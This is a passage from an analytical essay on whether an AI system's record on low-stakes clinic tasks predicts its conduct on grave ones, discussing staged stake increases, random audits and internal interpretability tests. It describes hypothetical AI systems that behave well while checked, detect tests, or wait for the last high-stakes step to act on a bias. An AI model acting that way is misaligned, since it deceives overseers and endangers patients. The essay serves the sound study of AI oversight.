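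Vandenburgh asks for robustness only to changes that users can expect to meet. A Covid-19 detector that misclassifies SARS as Covid-19 may be fine where SARS is very rare, but not in a hospital with many SARS patients. The clinic already plans to use its system for higher-stakes decisions, so it can expect the stakes to change.

These tests need only inputs and outputs, which counts against premise 4 if "understanding" means insight into the mechanism. But someone has to think of changing the background, and in the chest x-ray case researchers got that idea from a tool that estimates which parts of an image most influenced the model's answer. When they paired healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid-19 patients, the model did worse, which showed that the background mattered.

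A small example of Vandenburgh's shows why the tool alone wouldn't have been enough. A model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 1, changing *y* from 0 to 1 raises *z* from 1 to 1.3, so *y* plainly affects the calculation. Yet the answer is always correct. If *y* stood for high stakes, an inspector would find stakes at work inside a system whose answers never depend on them. The record of such a system would transfer perfectly well.

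### Raising the stakes in steps

The clinic could also collect real outcomes at gradually higher stakes. After prescription renewals, it might let the system propose dose changes, then new prescriptions for minor complaints, and finally decisions about blood thinners, with doctors checking every answer. The clinic wouldn't need to understand the system to do this, and each step would provide evidence from a class of cases closer to the high-stakes one.

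Raising the stakes in steps helps more when the system's conduct changes gradually. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 2% to 4% over successive steps, the clinic can anticipate further failures. A sudden change is harder to anticipate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system starts to misbehave above some level of stakes, that this level is equally likely to fall at any of six steps, and that the doctors would be certain to notice. The first step then carries a 5% risk. After five steps without misbehavior, the total risk has fallen from 30% to just under 7%, but all of it now lies at the sixth step. The last step is therefore slightly more likely to go wrong than the first one was, and a mistake there does the most harm.

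The clinic is still far better off than if it had started with the gravest decisions, where it would have faced the whole 30% risk at once. Using twelve steps instead of six would lower the risk at the last step to about 3.4%. But each step needs enough cases to be informative, and there may not be many decisions of intermediate gravity.

A patient agent makes the steps harder to interpret. Atakan and colleagues model an adviser and a possibly biased decision-maker. The AI system corresponds to the decision-maker, since it is the party that might abuse the other's trust. The total stakes are fixed, and in the main version of the model the adviser decides how much to put into each period. If the possible bias is large and the decision-maker's reputation is bad enough, both sides do best when the stakes start small and grow. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the stakes are at the start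 and the faster they grow.

The adviser sets the stakes so that a biased decision-maker gains exactly as much by behaving well as by acting on the bias. A biased decision-maker therefore sometimes behaves well and sometimes doesn't, so each period of good behaviour is some evidence that a decision-maker isn't biased. If later periods were much more valuable than the current one, a biased decision-maker would always wait to act on the bias, and good behaviour now would not be evidence either way. A clinic that wanted to set its steps this way would have to know its system's goals and its predictions about what would happen next, which is much more insight than the method seemed to require.

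In the model, starting small is meant to keep the relationship useful for as long as possible. The adviser prefers not to expose a biased decision-maker at the outset, because honest communication would then end. In the last period, a biased decision-maker has no future trust to protect, so it acts on its bias. A clinic, by contrast, wants to discover any problem before the last step. It might do better to conceal which step is last, because an agent that expects nothing bigger to come has more reason to misbehave while the doctors are still checking.

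In practice, the last step often brings a new kind of situation as well as higher stakes. In Utah's programme, for example, the AI goes from supervised renewals to unsupervised ones. If a system can tell when doctors are checking, no number of checked cases will show what it does when they aren't. Doctors could still audit a random sample afterwards, as long as the system couldn't tell which cases they would pick.

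### The extrapolator's circle

Where the clinic can't collect outcomes, researchers might look inside the system just far enough to learn whether stakes affect how it works. The philosopher Daniel Steel describes the obvious difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. A toxicologist who tests a chemical on rats to learn what it does to people has to show that rats and people are alike in the relevant ways. But if she knew enough about the chemical's effects on people to show that, she wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. The clinic seems to face the same problem. Its record on renewals is evidence about blood thinners only if the system handles both in relevantly similar ways, and the clinic seems unable to learn that without already knowing how the system handles blood thinners.

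Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms. A toxicologist works out how the chemical acts in rats, then compares only the stages where rats and people are likely to differ. Late stages are especially useful because any earlier difference that affects the outcome should show up there. One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. By comparing how the species process it, scientists could conclude that rats are the better guide to people. They needed some knowledge of human biology, but much less than the extrapolation itself would provide.

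Choosing the right class is in some ways easier with an AI system. The same network handles both the minor task and the grave one, so researchers can run copies on matched files, record every internal value, change one of those values and run the copy again. They also don't need to know the right answer or wait for an outcome such as a patient's stroke. Researchers suppressed a Claude model's internal signs of having recognised a test and learned that its clean results were a poor guide, without needing to understand most of the network.

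In other ways it is harder. Biologists already know the main stages by which a liver breaks down a poison, but nobody knows the corresponding stages for most of what a language model does. Researchers could compare the last stage, the output, but that would be just another behavioural experiment. Also, human liver cells in a dish are still human liver cells, whereas a system may detect that a grave task in a laboratory is a test. Researchers would then be comparing how it handles minor tasks with how it handles pretend grave ones. Steel's method breaks the circle only if the system processes the experimental task as it would a real one.

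Even so, an imperfect internal test can be more useful than any number of renewals. The coin-flip hypothesis had a 5% probability, which kept the expected failure rate at high stakes from falling below 2.5%. Suppose an internal test detects 90% of the systems that fit this hypothesis and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it doesn't flag a system, the probability that the system fits the hypothesis falls from 5% to about 0.6%, and the lower limit on its expected failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

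But the 90% figure would most likely come from systems that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave at high stakes. If the test detects only 30% of the systems that develop the fault by accident, a clean result lowers the 5% only to 3.7%, and the limit to 1.9%. The test has its own track record, so someone also has to decide which systems belong in its reference class.
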